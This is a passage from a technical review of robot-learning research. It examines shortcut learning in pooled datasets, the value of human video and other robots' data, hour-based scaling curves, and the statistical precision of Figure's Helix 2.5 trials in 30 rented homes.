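Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, argue that large pooled datasets have the same fault as the two labs. They examined 27 of the datasets in Open X-Embodiment, converting the first image of each demonstration into an embedding. They measured the diversity within a dataset $D$, and the disparity between $m$ datasets, as

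$$S_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D}\big[e^{-t\lVert x-y\rVert^2}\big]}, \qquad S_{\text{disp}} = \frac{m(m-1)}{\sum_{i\ne j}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i,\,y\sim D_j}\big[e^{-t\lVert x-y\rVert^2}\big]}$$

Diversity and disparity are each defined as one divided by an average similarity, where $t$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. Diversity is equivalent to an order-2 Vendi score with a suitable similarity function. Disparity divided by diversity measures fragmentation, which is high when the images within each dataset are similar to one another but very different from those in the other datasets.

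Every dataset was much less diverse than common collections of photographs, and DROID was still several orders of magnitude less diverse. The datasets also hardly overlapped. Only 165 of the 182,158 distinct tasks appeared in more than one dataset. Images from different datasets are rarely very similar, although robot images overall are not especially different from one another, since most show tabletops in rooms.

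Some individual datasets also contain separate groups of similar data. In one from Berkeley, the background changed as people moved around the lab, and the task happened to change at the same times, so a model could learn to infer the task from the background. In another, only the lighting changed from time to time, independently of the task, so it created no such shortcut.

To measure how strongly a task $u$ and an irrelevant feature $v$ go together, Xing and colleagues use normalised mutual information:

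$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

where $I$ is the information they share and $H$ is the uncertainty in each. It is 1 for the original two labs and 0 after a 50% exchange. For two equally large datasets with no tasks or backgrounds in common, and no link between the two within either dataset, it equals $4/(C+4)$, where $C$ is the total variety inside them in bits. If each lab had four tables and four tasks of its own, $C$ would be 8 and the result would be one third. The table would still reveal the lab, but that would only narrow eight tasks to four, so the policy would have to read the instruction.

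They also give an upper limit for datasets that partly overlap, but it is wrong in some cases because it depends on which values the datasets share, not on how often those values occur in each. Suppose both labs have both tables and both tasks, but each uses its own table 99% of the time and its own task 99% of the time. The limit is then 0, while the true value is 0.86. A few shared examples may therefore do little to remove a shortcut, even if the datasets contain all the same values.

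Their experiments support the general argument. In simulation, they trained three kinds of policy on two datasets, each with its own camera angles and object positions, then tested the missing combinations. Widening the range of angles within each dataset, or bringing the two ranges closer together, made all three rely less on the shortcut. But when they gave each task its own viewpoint, raising the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10, one policy's success on new combinations fell to zero because the extra viewpoints had given it more clues to the task.

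In an experiment with a real arm, the researchers trained the VLA π0 on two objects, each recorded from a different camera, and then swapped the cameras. People watched the trials and scored, from 0 to 1, how much the robot followed the camera angle instead of the instruction.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
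| Plus a third object, recorded from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus generated images from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object linked the two viewpoints because the policy was trained on one instruction from both angles. It also added demonstrations, which may explain part of the improvement, but the generated images helped without any new recording. In a separate test, pasting each object into the other's scene reduced the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25. The experiments were small, with about ten trials per condition, and Xing and colleagues haven't tried the remedies on all of Open X-Embodiment or identified which shortcuts its policies use.

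A team can also change how often it samples each dataset during training. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) reports that Re-Mix, which learns these sampling weights automatically, beat equal weighting of Open X-Embodiment's datasets by over 40% and human-chosen weights by over 20%. Re-Mix did worse than an equal split in the tests by Zha and colleagues, so its benefit seems to depend on the data.

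### The same data can mislead one policy more than another

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that closely matches the two-lab example. A simulated robot had to put a block on the left or the right, and in training the background was always brown for left and white for right. After 400 demonstrations, π0 and π0.5 succeeded in 94% and 97% of trials with the familiar pairings. With the backgrounds swapped, both failed every time and always attempted the task that had gone with that background in training.

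Another VLA, SmolVLA, never took the shortcut, though it succeeded in only 5% of the swapped trials. Replacing its pretrained vision-language model made it follow the background every time. Neither the size nor the general ability of the vision-language model predicted which policies would take the shortcut. Shortcuts therefore depend on the policy as well as the data, so auditing a dataset alone cannot show how much harm a given pairing will do.

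Gerigk and colleagues also tested a change to training that they call task scrubbing. They add a small network trained to predict the task from the image features, and train the policy's visual part to make those predictions wrong. This makes the image less reliable for identifying the task, so the policy relies more on the instruction. Task scrubbing raised π0's success with swapped backgrounds from 0% to 62%. With the same change, π0.5 succeeded 39% of the time with swapped backgrounds, and its success with the familiar pairings fell from 97% to 57%.

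Theory on misleading cues suggests that a better training objective is unlikely to make up for places missing from the training data. Here, though, the policy already had a reliable cue, the instruction, and only needed to use it. Scrubbing couldn't teach the policy to open a kind of drawer it had never seen.

### Variety that the pool doesn't contain

Re-sampling a dataset also can't show the effect of adding data it doesn't contain. All of AgiBot World's scenes are in one facility, so Shi and colleagues could measure how much performance suffered when they removed most of the scenes, but not how much adding lived-in homes would help.

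Researchers also need to know which recordings differ in the feature they want to study. They can sort by scene or task because the collectors labelled both, but few datasets list counter heights or how stiffly a drawer moves. Xing and colleagues measured the variety of images and instructions but couldn't precisely measure the variety of object positions or grasps, which may matter more for the robot's movements.

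An audit can still reduce the work of collecting new data by showing which combinations are missing. The two labs would need to record the cup on the wooden table and the sponge on the white one, but they wouldn't need a third table or task.

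## Large training runs: when other robots, human video and web images count as experience

Many recent policies learn from data collected in places their robot has never entered. A company might send its mobile robot to 100 homes, clamp lighter arms to worktops in other homes, film people cooking in thousands more, and start from a model trained on captioned web images. Counting only the 100 homes the robot visited leaves out everything the policy learned elsewhere, but including every place in every source would overstate its experience, because a robot learns less from a photograph of a kitchen than from an afternoon of work there. Developers can measure what a source contributes by retraining the policy without it.

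### Removing one source at a time

Black and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 without data from fixed arms in other homes, without data from laboratory robots, without either of these, and without web images. The laboratory data came from several kinds of robot at simple tabletops and covered tasks from folding shirts to grinding coffee beans. The web data taught the model to caption images, answer questions about them and locate objects.

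Leaving out either source of data from other robots made π0.5 significantly worse at four household tasks in unfamiliar rooms, and leaving out both made it worse still. It also became worse at picking out a named object, whether or not the kind of object was familiar. Leaving out web images did not significantly change its average performance on the household tasks, but it made the robot significantly worse with unfamiliar kinds of object, such as funnels. Black and colleagues suggest that web images give the model broad knowledge of physical objects, which helps it follow instructions about things no robot in its training data has handled.

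Measuring breadth by counting homes gives the laboratory data no value, although that data helped the policy generalise. The laboratory robots added no kitchens or bedrooms, yet the policy did worse in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms when their data was left out. They did add tasks, and some of these, such as putting dishes in a bin, resembled the tests.

The household average also hides differences between tasks. Without web images, performance dropped substantially on putting an item in a drawer, which involves a wide range of objects, but held up well on putting dishes in the sink.

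Web images also influence what the robot decides to do. The model first writes a short instruction, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movement. In a separate test, Black and colleagues kept the part that produces movement and replaced only the part that writes instructions. Versions trained without web images, or without spoken coaching from people, did significantly worse. The coaching made up only about 11% of the mobile robots' training examples for writing instructions.

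These experiments show that the data sources matter, but not which of their properties do. Excluding the data from fixed arms reduces the number of homes, tasks and hours of practice all at once.

### A kitchen that only people have filmed

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), asked whether a place where only people have worked counts as experience for a robot. Their demonstrators wore a phone on the head and small cameras on the wrists. Software recovered the position of each hand, and the team treated the palm and two fingers as a robot's gripper. They didn't estimate when a hand closed on an object, so the model had to learn gripping from robot data alone.

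Researchers recorded three to five hours of human video for each of four tests, then trained π0.5 further on an equal mix of that video and robot data from the most similar task. In each test, one thing appeared only in the human video.

| Test | What only the human video contained | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting spice bottles on a rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
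| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs into cartons | The rule of sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The figures are success rates for the spice and dresser tests, a score for clearing the table, and sorting accuracy for the eggs. The average across all four tests rises from 42% to 66%, a factor of about 1.6. Kareer and colleagues describe the improvement as nearly a doubling, which is accurate for the two unfamiliar rooms but not for the overall average. Each result comes from 20 to 40 trials.

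The team then repeated the tests with six levels of pretraining. The lowest used only a general model of images and text, with no robot data. The next four used 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the combinations of scene and task recorded on the types of robot in the tests. The highest added data from many other robots. At every level, they trained one policy with the human video and one without.

Human video didn't help the narrowly trained policies at the two lowest levels. On the dresser test it gave no benefit up to the 50% level and may have done harm. At 75% and 100% the gains were large, and data from other robots increased them further. A few hours of film from one kitchen raised the success of the most broadly trained policy by 39 points.

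Kareer and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes from an image before choosing a movement. They plotted these with t-SNE, which draws complex data as a two-dimensional map. Without robot pretraining, images of people and robots formed separate groups. The groups overlapped more as pretraining became more diverse. A model trained on many arms, cameras and rooms may learn to represent what they share, such as something reaching for a bottle, and then represent human hands in a similar way.

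The maps are suggestive, but t-SNE can distort distances, and overlap and success could increase together without one causing the other. The explanation still agrees with Yang, Finn and Sadigh's finding that data from another robot helps most when the policy can relate it to the target robot.

Human video mostly taught the robot what to do, and improved its dexterity less. In the spice test, failures from attempting the wrong step or putting something in the wrong place fell from 39% to 6% of trials, while failures from clumsiness fell only from 29% to 23%. On the dresser, wrong choices fell from 62% to 23%, but clumsy failures rose from 12% to 26%, probably because the robot now got far enough into the task to make them. Egg sorting was an exception, with far fewer clumsy failures but almost as many wrong choices as before.

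### Why the value of one source depends on the others

The value of human video $H$ to a policy pretrained on data $P$ can be written as

$$V(H \mid P) = S(P + H) - S(P)$$

where $S$ is the success rate after training on the data in brackets. Suppose that breadth were simply the set of situations that appear in at least one source. Human video could then never add more to a broad collection than to a narrow one, because the broad collection would already contain more of what the video shows. The unseen-mass model of Felix and Yanase works this way. Kareer and colleagues found the opposite, with $V$ rising from about zero to 39 points on the spice test as $P$ became broader.

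This could happen in at least two ways. Broad pretraining may let the policy translate a person's movements into its own, as the overlapping representations suggest. Or a poorly trained policy may drop the bottles so often that knowing the kitchen doesn't help. Under either explanation, the value of an hour of human video relative to an hour of robot data isn't fixed. A start-up with robot recordings from three rooms could buy a thousand hours of human video and gain very little.

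Even with broad pretraining, the usefulness of human video relative to data from the target robot varies by task. Human video was nearly as useful as a comparable amount of target-robot data for the egg and dresser tasks, but clearly less useful for clearing the table. On that task, about seven and a half hours of data from a different robot arm had a similar effect to the human video, so a person may be roughly equivalent to one more unfamiliar kind of robot as a source of training data.

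It is less certain that the diversity of the pretraining data caused these changes, because the amount of data probably changed too. A quarter of the combinations of scene and task would normally contain far fewer hours than the full set, and Kareer and colleagues describe the transfer as growing with both the size and the diversity of the data.

In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) give another example of how pretraining changes the value of robot data. Their policy, DreamZero, starts from a model that generates video. It predicts the next video frames and the robot's next movements together, so what the model learned from internet video about how objects move can guide the robot. They trained it on about 500 hours of robot data from 22 environments, including homes, restaurants and shops.

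In a shortened training run, DreamZero earned 50% of the points on simple pick-and-place tasks. VLAs of similar size that started from an image-and-text model with no robot experience, then trained on the same robot data, earned none. With full training, DreamZero averaged 62.2% on familiar tasks in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects, compared with 27.4% for the best VLA trained on thousands of hours of other robots' data. On tasks absent from its robot data, such as untying shoelaces and ironing, DreamZero averaged 39.5% against 16.3%.

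Internet video therefore seems able to replace some robot experience. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the video, because DreamZero also has a different design and learns from its robot data by predicting video as well as movements. When Ye and colleagues added 12 minutes of human video of nine unfamiliar tasks, average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. The standard errors are 7.6 and 10.4 points, so chance could account for much of that gain.

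### Curves measured in hours

Several developers have published curves showing that policies improve steadily with more pretraining data. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of handling objects in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a policy on 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) presented a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings that people made with hand-held grippers. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) and *Motus2* (2026) also varied the amount of human video.

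The curves look alike, but they measure different things.

| Model | What increased | How the developers measured improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0, Generalist AI | Number of recorded movement sequences | Error in predicting the next action, after further training on 16 sets of tasks | Error fell as a power law |
| EgoScale, Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video | Error in predicting people's hand movements; task completion by a robot | Completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71 |
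| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | 0 to about 20,000 hours from hand-held grippers | Prediction error; success in unfamiliar places | Success rose from 26% to 75% |
| *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* | 0 to 7,831 hours of human video | Success on four real tasks | Success rose at every step |
| *Motus2* | 2,000 to 20,000 hours of human video | Error in predicting people's hand movements | Error fell steadily with each doubling |

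Generalist's law has the form

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}$$

where $L$ is the prediction error on a task, $D$ is the amount of pretraining data, and $D_c$ and $\alpha_D$ are constants that the company fits for that task. Prediction error can be a poor guide to success on a real robot, as Lin and colleagues found. The company also ran blind comparisons on robots, and more pretraining data gave higher success rates after the same 5.6 hours of training for the task. Model size mattered as well. Its models with one billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data early, while those with six or seven billion continued to improve.

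The figures Generalist AI published are weak evidence for its claim that the quality and diversity of data matter more than volume. It pretrained models on eight datasets from three suppliers and compared the models' prediction errors on tasks meant to test generalisation. For one supplier, recordings in which people did anything they liked gave an error 1% lower than recordings of specific tasks. But the lowest error came from another supplier's recordings of specific tasks, and the highest was less than 4% above that. The comparison gives each dataset's supplier and type, but not how many hours it contains or how many places it was recorded in.

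Zheng and colleagues fitted a different kind of curve to five amounts of human video:

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln D$$

They define $D$ as the number of hours, but the squared error $L$ would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula gives sensible values if $D$ is in thousands of hours, with an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. The predicted error would still reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the line has to flatten before then.

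They report "no evidence of diminishing returns", but this is true only for each doubling of the amount of video. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours reduces the error by the same amount as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes ten times as much additional video.

The robot in this study had to do delicate tasks such as separating one card from a deck or moving liquid with a syringe. It first trained on 100 demonstrations of each task, or 20 for rolling up a shirt. The rise in task completion therefore measures how well human video prepares a robot to learn difficult skills, but it is weak evidence of whether the robot could use those skills in a room it had never seen.

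The Xiaomi study has the most relevant test. All versions of the model had the same further training on robot data, much of it from homes. They were then tested on storing shoes, packing bags, and tidying tables and sofas in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects. The success rate was 26% without gripper recordings, 53% with 2,500 hours of them, 69% with 10,000 and 75% with 20,000. From 2,500 hours onwards, each doubling removed about a fifth of the remaining failures on average. The company stopped this study at 20,000 hours because of the cost of computing, so the results don't show what the other 80,000 hours it had collected contributed.

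### More hours usually mean more places

None of these curves can show whether robots improve because they have more data or because the data comes from more places. A company that doubles its hours of recordings normally sends people to new homes and shops to make them, so the number of hours and the number of places tend to rise together, as they did in HubEgo-100K.

How much the two overlap in a given curve depends on how the developers drew the smaller datasets. Suppose a collection has 10,000 scenes, each with 20 six-minute recordings, for a total of 20,000 hours. That is two hours per scene, close to the average in the data that Zheng and colleagues used. A team could draw a 1,000-hour subset in several ways.

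| How the team draws 1,000 hours | Scenes in the subset | Increase in scenes from 1,000 to 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every recording from randomly chosen scenes | 500 | 20 times |
| Recordings at random from the whole collection | about 6,400 | 1.6 times |
| One recording from every scene | 10,000 | None |

All three would produce a curve with the same horizontal axis. Adding whole scenes increases both the hours and the number of places, while adding one recording from every scene increases only the hours, so any improvement comes from more practice in each place.

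Suppose the failure rate $F$ depends on the number of places $M$ and the hours per place $K$:

$$F \propto M^{-a}\,K^{-b}$$

If the number of places grows with total hours $H$ as $M \propto H^{g}$, then

$$F \propto H^{-[\,g a + (1-g) b\,]}$$

A curve plotted against hours gives only the number in square brackets, which is about 0.3 for Xiaomi's results between 2,500 and 20,000 hours. If the number of places grew as the square root of hours ($g = 0.5$), that value would fit both $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0$, where only the number of places matters, and $a = 0$ and $b = 0.6$, where only the hours per place matter.

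Which of these two possibilities is true affects how a company with a fixed number of hours to record should divide them. Spreading the same hours over twice as many homes would cut failures by about a third if only the number of places matters, but increase them by half if only hours per place matter. Experiments with smaller datasets make the second possibility unlikely, but they don't show where between the two a policy pretrained on 20,000 hours would fall.

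*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* increased the amount of human video while keeping the robot data and the number of training steps the same, so neither extra robot data nor longer training explains the improvement. But the larger video subsets also contained more distinct footage and could have included more places.

The choice of test recordings can make the problem worse. *Motus2* measures error on recordings held out from training, but it splits the data only by recording, so the same kitchen could appear in both the training and test sets. If it does, error may fall partly because the model has learned those particular kitchens, and that part of the improvement isn't evidence that the model will do better in the next customer's home.

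### Fixed hours, different numbers of places

To separate the effect of the number of places from that of hours, a developer could draw 2,000 hours from 200 places with 10 hours each, from 1,000 places with two hours each, and from 4,000 places with half an hour each. All three sets would need the same mix of tasks and types of building, or the set with more places might also have more kinds of work. The developer would then train a model on each set, using the same number of steps and the same robot data, and test the models in many unfamiliar homes. A fourth set, with eight hours from each of 1,000 places, would show what extra hours add when the number of places stays the same.

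The answer would apply only to models with similar pretraining. Human video did not help policies trained on narrow robot data, so the developer would ideally repeat the comparison with both a narrow and a broad set of other sources.

Black and colleagues came closest to answering the question about places by comparing versions of their model trained in 3 to 104 homes, but every version had already learned from other robots in many more homes.

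Among experiments that matched hours of data, the one by Ye and colleagues came closest to the scale of the large training runs. They trained DreamZero on 500 hours of diverse data and, separately, on 500 hours of repetitive data, then tested both versions on simple picking and placing in unfamiliar places. The version trained on diverse data reached 50% task progress and the other reached 33%, a difference of a little over two standard errors. The repetitive set had 70 tasks, with many demonstrations of each and objects in similar positions. For the diverse set, the team retired each task after 50 episodes and encouraged operators to propose new ones. They describe the datasets as differing in tasks and arrangements, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of places.

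Xiaomi may already have enough data for the missing comparison. Its scaling study used only about a fifth of the company's gripper recordings, which come from homes, shops, offices, industrial sites and outdoor spaces. If the company knows where each recording took place, it could assemble several 20,000-hour sets that cover different numbers of places, train a model on each, and run its existing test in unfamiliar rooms. Each model would take about as much computing as the largest run in that study, and Xiaomi wouldn't need to record anything new.

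## Trials in places the robot has never seen

In a field trial, a team takes a trained robot to places where none of its training data was collected and records how often it completes its task. This tests transfer more directly than any count or metric of the training data's breadth. But the result depends on which places the team chooses and what it accepts as success, and how new a place is to the robot is as hard to measure as how broad a dataset is.

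### Thirty rented homes

In September 2026, Figure tested a model called Helix 2.5 on its humanoid robot in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company had rented the homes and did no new training for them, according to its chief executive, Adcock (2026).

*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026) reproduces the company's counts for Helix 2.5 and for a comparison policy that was not pretrained on recordings of people. The robot had to make a bed, fold towels and tidy up toys.

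| Task | What the robot had to complete | Helix 2.5 | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both corners of the duvet at the top of the bed, duvet spread flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

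Figure's text gives 9% for the control, but the counts in its chart come to 8.3%.

Trials earned no credit for partial progress, and any trial in which a person had to step in for safety counted as a failure. The robot had one minute for each toy, three for each towel, and one for each pillow and each side of the duvet. Before each trial, people scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables, dropped the towels in any position and rumpled the bedding. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind.

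All-or-nothing scoring penalises tasks with many steps. If the robot has the same chance $p$ of putting away each of 14 toys, and the attempts are independent, it finishes the job with probability $p^{14}$. A 40% success rate then corresponds to $p \approx 0.94$. The same calculation for four towels gives 0.89 per towel. So although toys had the lowest score in the table, the robot may have been more reliable with a single toy than with a single towel. The true rates per item are probably somewhat lower, because failures tend to happen together. For example, a robot that gets stuck behind a sofa may miss several toys at once.

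### What was new and what was familiar

The robot had been trained on all three tasks, but the homes and objects were new to it. Figure started from one pretrained model and trained a separate policy for each task on data from other places. It used one fixed version of each policy in all 30 homes. The trial therefore tests whether a robot trained to make beds can make an unfamiliar bed, and it provides no evidence about chores the robot has never been taught.

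Figure set aside the toys, towels and bedding for the tests beforehand. An AI model compared them with the data for the three tasks, and people then checked its conclusions. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces were already in the homes, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

The pretraining data, called Index, also contained some examples of such work. Figure uses a phone app to pay people to film themselves doing chores and jobs. None of the three test tasks made up more than 1.90% of Index, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. That limits how far the dataset could have been built around the test, but 1.90% of a huge dataset may still be a lot of practice. Index was growing by about 35 minutes of video per second, so 1.90% of one day's uploads would be about 960 hours before filtering.

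Figure describes Index as the most diverse robot training dataset ever built. In support, Figure's *Introducing Index* lists 373 distinct tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments per 1,000 hours. Multiplying these rates by the total hours doesn't give reliable totals, because later recordings increasingly repeat earlier tasks and objects. The rates are also hard to compare with those of other datasets. HubEgo-100K averages about 1,500 environments per 1,000 hours, 13 times the rate for Index, but Figure doesn't define an environment, so the two datasets may count environments differently.

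To keep Index varied, the company also converts each video segment into an embedding and discards the segment if it is too similar to footage already accepted. This should remove a lot of repetition, but it could also discard useful experience that looks redundant on video, such as opening a stiff drawer.

The test homes may not represent the homes where people would use the robot. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) says the video still looked like 30 well-lit show homes. 爱范儿 points out that rented homes may lack ordinary mess, such as Lego on the carpet or a charging cable down the side of the sofa. All 30 homes were also in one region, so they have some of the same limitations as the fifty houses in one city. They are still far more varied than one laboratory, and a company that plans to sell first to people in the Bay Area might reasonably begin there.

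### The effect of pretraining on people

The control policy had the same design, task data, training settings and test conditions as Helix 2.5. It differed only in starting from random values instead of a model pretrained on Index. The difference of 48 percentage points is therefore good evidence that this pretraining helped a great deal.

However, almost any competent pretraining might have beaten a random start by a wide margin. The pouring policies of Lin and colleagues, for instance, hardly worked without a pretrained image encoder. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a vision-language model trained on images and text. A second control that started from such a model and used the same task data would show how much Index adds to what robots can already learn from the internet.

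The comparison also can't show that the variety of Index caused the improvement. A third control could use the same number of hours from a few hundred homes. If that control did much worse than Helix 2.5 in the 30 test homes, variety would be the likely reason.

Figure varied the amount of data in another experiment. It pretrained four models on nested subsets of Index, the largest eight times the size of the smallest, gave them all the same further training, and measured how well each predicted a robot's next action. The error fell steadily with each doubling of the data. Using the results from the models trained on less data, the company predicted the error of the model trained on the most to within 0.54% of the range covered by the experiment. The trend is impressively regular, but it concerns prediction error, and the larger subsets may well have included more homes. It doesn't show how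 much more data would raise 56% to 90%.

### How precise is 56%?

If the 420 trials were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 points either way. But trials in the same home share a bed, a floor and the gaps between the furniture, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The formula for clustered samples, introduced earlier for training data, applies to test homes as well:

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{MK}\,\big[1+(K-1)r\big]}$$

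Here $p$ is the success rate, $M$ the number of homes, $K$ the number of trials in each, and $r$ the correlation between trials in the same home. Figure's totals give an average of 14 trials per home, though the split can't have been even because 140 trials of each task don't divide equally among 30 homes. With $r = 0.2$, the 420 trials provide as much information as about 117 independent ones. The margin is therefore 9 points, and the true average for homes like these could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 65%.

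The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. The margin would be 7 points with a correlation of 0.1 and 12 points with 0.4. The next table keeps the correlation at 0.2 and shows what Figure would have gained from other designs.

| Homes | Trials in each | Total trials | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 | 420 | ±9.0 points |
| 30 | 28 | 840 | ±8.5 |
| 30 | unlimited | unlimited | ±7.9 |
| 60 | 7 | 420 | ±7.0 |
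| 60 | 14 | 840 | ±6.4 |
| 420 | 1 | 420 | ±4.7 |

Doubling the number of trials in the same 30 homes barely helps, because it measures those homes more precisely without adding any others. Testing in twice as many homes with half as many trials in each would reduce the margin more without adding trials, though rent and transport would cost more. Figure would need about 97 homes, with 14 trials in each, to bring the margin down to 5 points.

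The comparison with the control is much more reliable than the 56% itself. Even if all the trials in a home had the same result, leaving only 30 independent observations for each policy, the 48-point difference would have a margin of error of about 20 points.

A buyer cares more about how well the robot works in their own home than about its average across homes. With a correlation of 0.2, success rates in individual homes would have a standard deviation of 22 points, so the robot would succeed between 34% and 78% of the time in roughly two thirds of homes. It would usually fail for some buyers, even though others found it fairly useful.

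Adcock and a colleague stressed that the robot had succeeded at least once in every home. This is weak evidence of even performance, because with 14 attempts per home, a robot that succeeds only 20% of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. The result does make extreme unevenness less likely. If success rates vary between homes according to a beta distribution, a common model for rates between 0 and 1, the chance of at least one success in all 30 homes is about 70% when the correlation between attempts in the same home is 0.2, and about 13% when it is 0.4.

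These margins reflect only the chance involved in drawing 30 homes from a larger set of similar homes, not the difference between rented homes and lived-in ones. If toys and cables on the floor halve the success rate, a trial in tidy rentals would not show the drop, even with a thousand homes.

### Three homes and partial credit

In 2025, Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes. A robot with wheels and two arms put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes. The researchers ran ten trials of each task in each home and report that the robot succeeded consistently.

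The score was roughly the percentage of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. This score can't be compared with Figure's success rate.

| Robot | Average share of toys put away | Trials with every toy put away |
|---|---|---|
| Always puts away 13 toys | 93% | 0% |
| Puts away all 14 in half its trials and none in the rest | 50% | 50% |

The first robot scores higher under partial credit, and the second scores higher under all-or-nothing scoring. Neither rule is wrong, since somebody who wants help with the tidying would prefer the first robot, while somebody who wants to come home to a clear floor might prefer the second. Partial credit also gives more information from each expensive trial, because it distinguishes a robot that missed one toy from one that never moved.

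The two studies would not be comparable even if their trials were rescored. Figure's robot had to walk around beds and handle bedding, and it used a separate policy for each task, whereas Black and colleagues used one model for all their tasks. The homes and objects also differed.

In the π0.5 trials, performance in the team's mock kitchens and bedrooms was representative of performance in the real homes. This matters because the experiment that varied the number of training homes from 3 to 104 took place in mock rooms. However, the trials covered only three real homes. With a correlation of 0.2 between trials in the same home, three homes could never provide more information than 15 independent trials, however many times the robot repeated the tasks.

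Results from Sunday Robotics, which is developing a rival home robot, are also hard to compare with Figure's. According to 极客公园, Sunday's ACT-2 system completed 778 of 785 autonomous attempts to fold laundry, or 99.1%. Each attempt involved one garment, whereas Figure's robot had to fold four towels in a row and put them in a basket. If each fold independently had a 99.1% chance of success, the chance of four successes in a row would be 96%, still well above Figure's 62%. But the trials also differed in their robots, laundry and surroundings, so the remaining gap doesn't show which company's robot generalises better.

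### How new is a new home?

Most reports count a home as new if nobody recorded training data there. By that rule, a flat with the same floor plan and fittings as one in the training data is as new as a farmhouse on another continent.

One alternative is to measure the distance from each test home to the most similar place in the training data:

$$\text{novelty}(h) = 1 - \max_i\,\mathrm{sim}(h, x_i)$$

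where $h$ is the test home, the $x_i$ are the training places, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is a similarity function between 0 and 1. The coverage measure described earlier averages the same best matches over a reference collection. If the reference collection consists of the test homes, their average novelty is exactly one minus the coverage score. Measuring how new the test is and measuring how broad the data is are therefore the same problem, with the same difficulty about wallpaper and stiff drawers. A company also has to give outsiders access to its training data before they can check either figure.

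A second approach is to describe what has changed, as *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* does with its categories of vision, language and action. The researchers applied the scheme in two case studies with real robots, running more than 1,600 trials across 14 kinds of change.

In these terms, an unfamiliar bedroom changes vision and action at once, because the bed looks different and the robot has to stand somewhere else to reach the pillows. Figure's policies each had a single fixed task, so the trials did not test how the robot would cope with new wording. Rewording made little difference in the simulated kitchens of Nasiriany and colleagues, so a test that also reworded its instructions could look harder without being much harder. The taxonomy lets researchers report which kinds of novelty a trial contained, but it does not by itself show how much of each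 there was, since a bed 2 cm higher and one 30 cm higher involve the same kind of change.

Perturbation benchmarks start from a scene where a policy works, then move the camera, change the light or shift the objects by controlled amounts. LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO do this with LIBERO, the simulated task set that Korniak and colleagues also used. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sums up studies of this kind and reports that policies are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting and background texture. This agrees with most of the factor experiments described earlier. It also suggests that a trial in a differently decorated room may be easier than it looks, while one in a familiar room with a shifted camera may be harder.

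The number of real-robot trials grows quickly with the number of conditions. Testing 14 kinds of change one at a time, at five levels each with ten trials per condition, takes 700 trials. Testing every pair of changes takes 22,750, which explains the interest in methods that pick out the most informative conditions. Simulation is the other way to reduce the number of real-robot trials. *X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark for policies intended for real robots, points out that developers have to compare many versions and settings of each policy, which is difficult with limited real-world testing.

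A home trial includes changes that a perturbation benchmark misses because nobody listed them, but they occur all at once and in unknown amounts. A team could get some of the benefits of both methods by measuring each test home on arrival, for instance the height of the bed, the space around it and the friction of the folding surface, and then checking which measurements predict failure. Thirty homes are enough to detect one or two strong patterns, but not to distinguish a dozen weaker ones.

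### Many testers instead of one

*X2Real* also notes that results are hard to reproduce because institutions use different robots, test sites and procedures. The usual remedy is to standardise everything, but then every policy is tested in the same few rooms, and developers may gradually tune their policies to those rooms.

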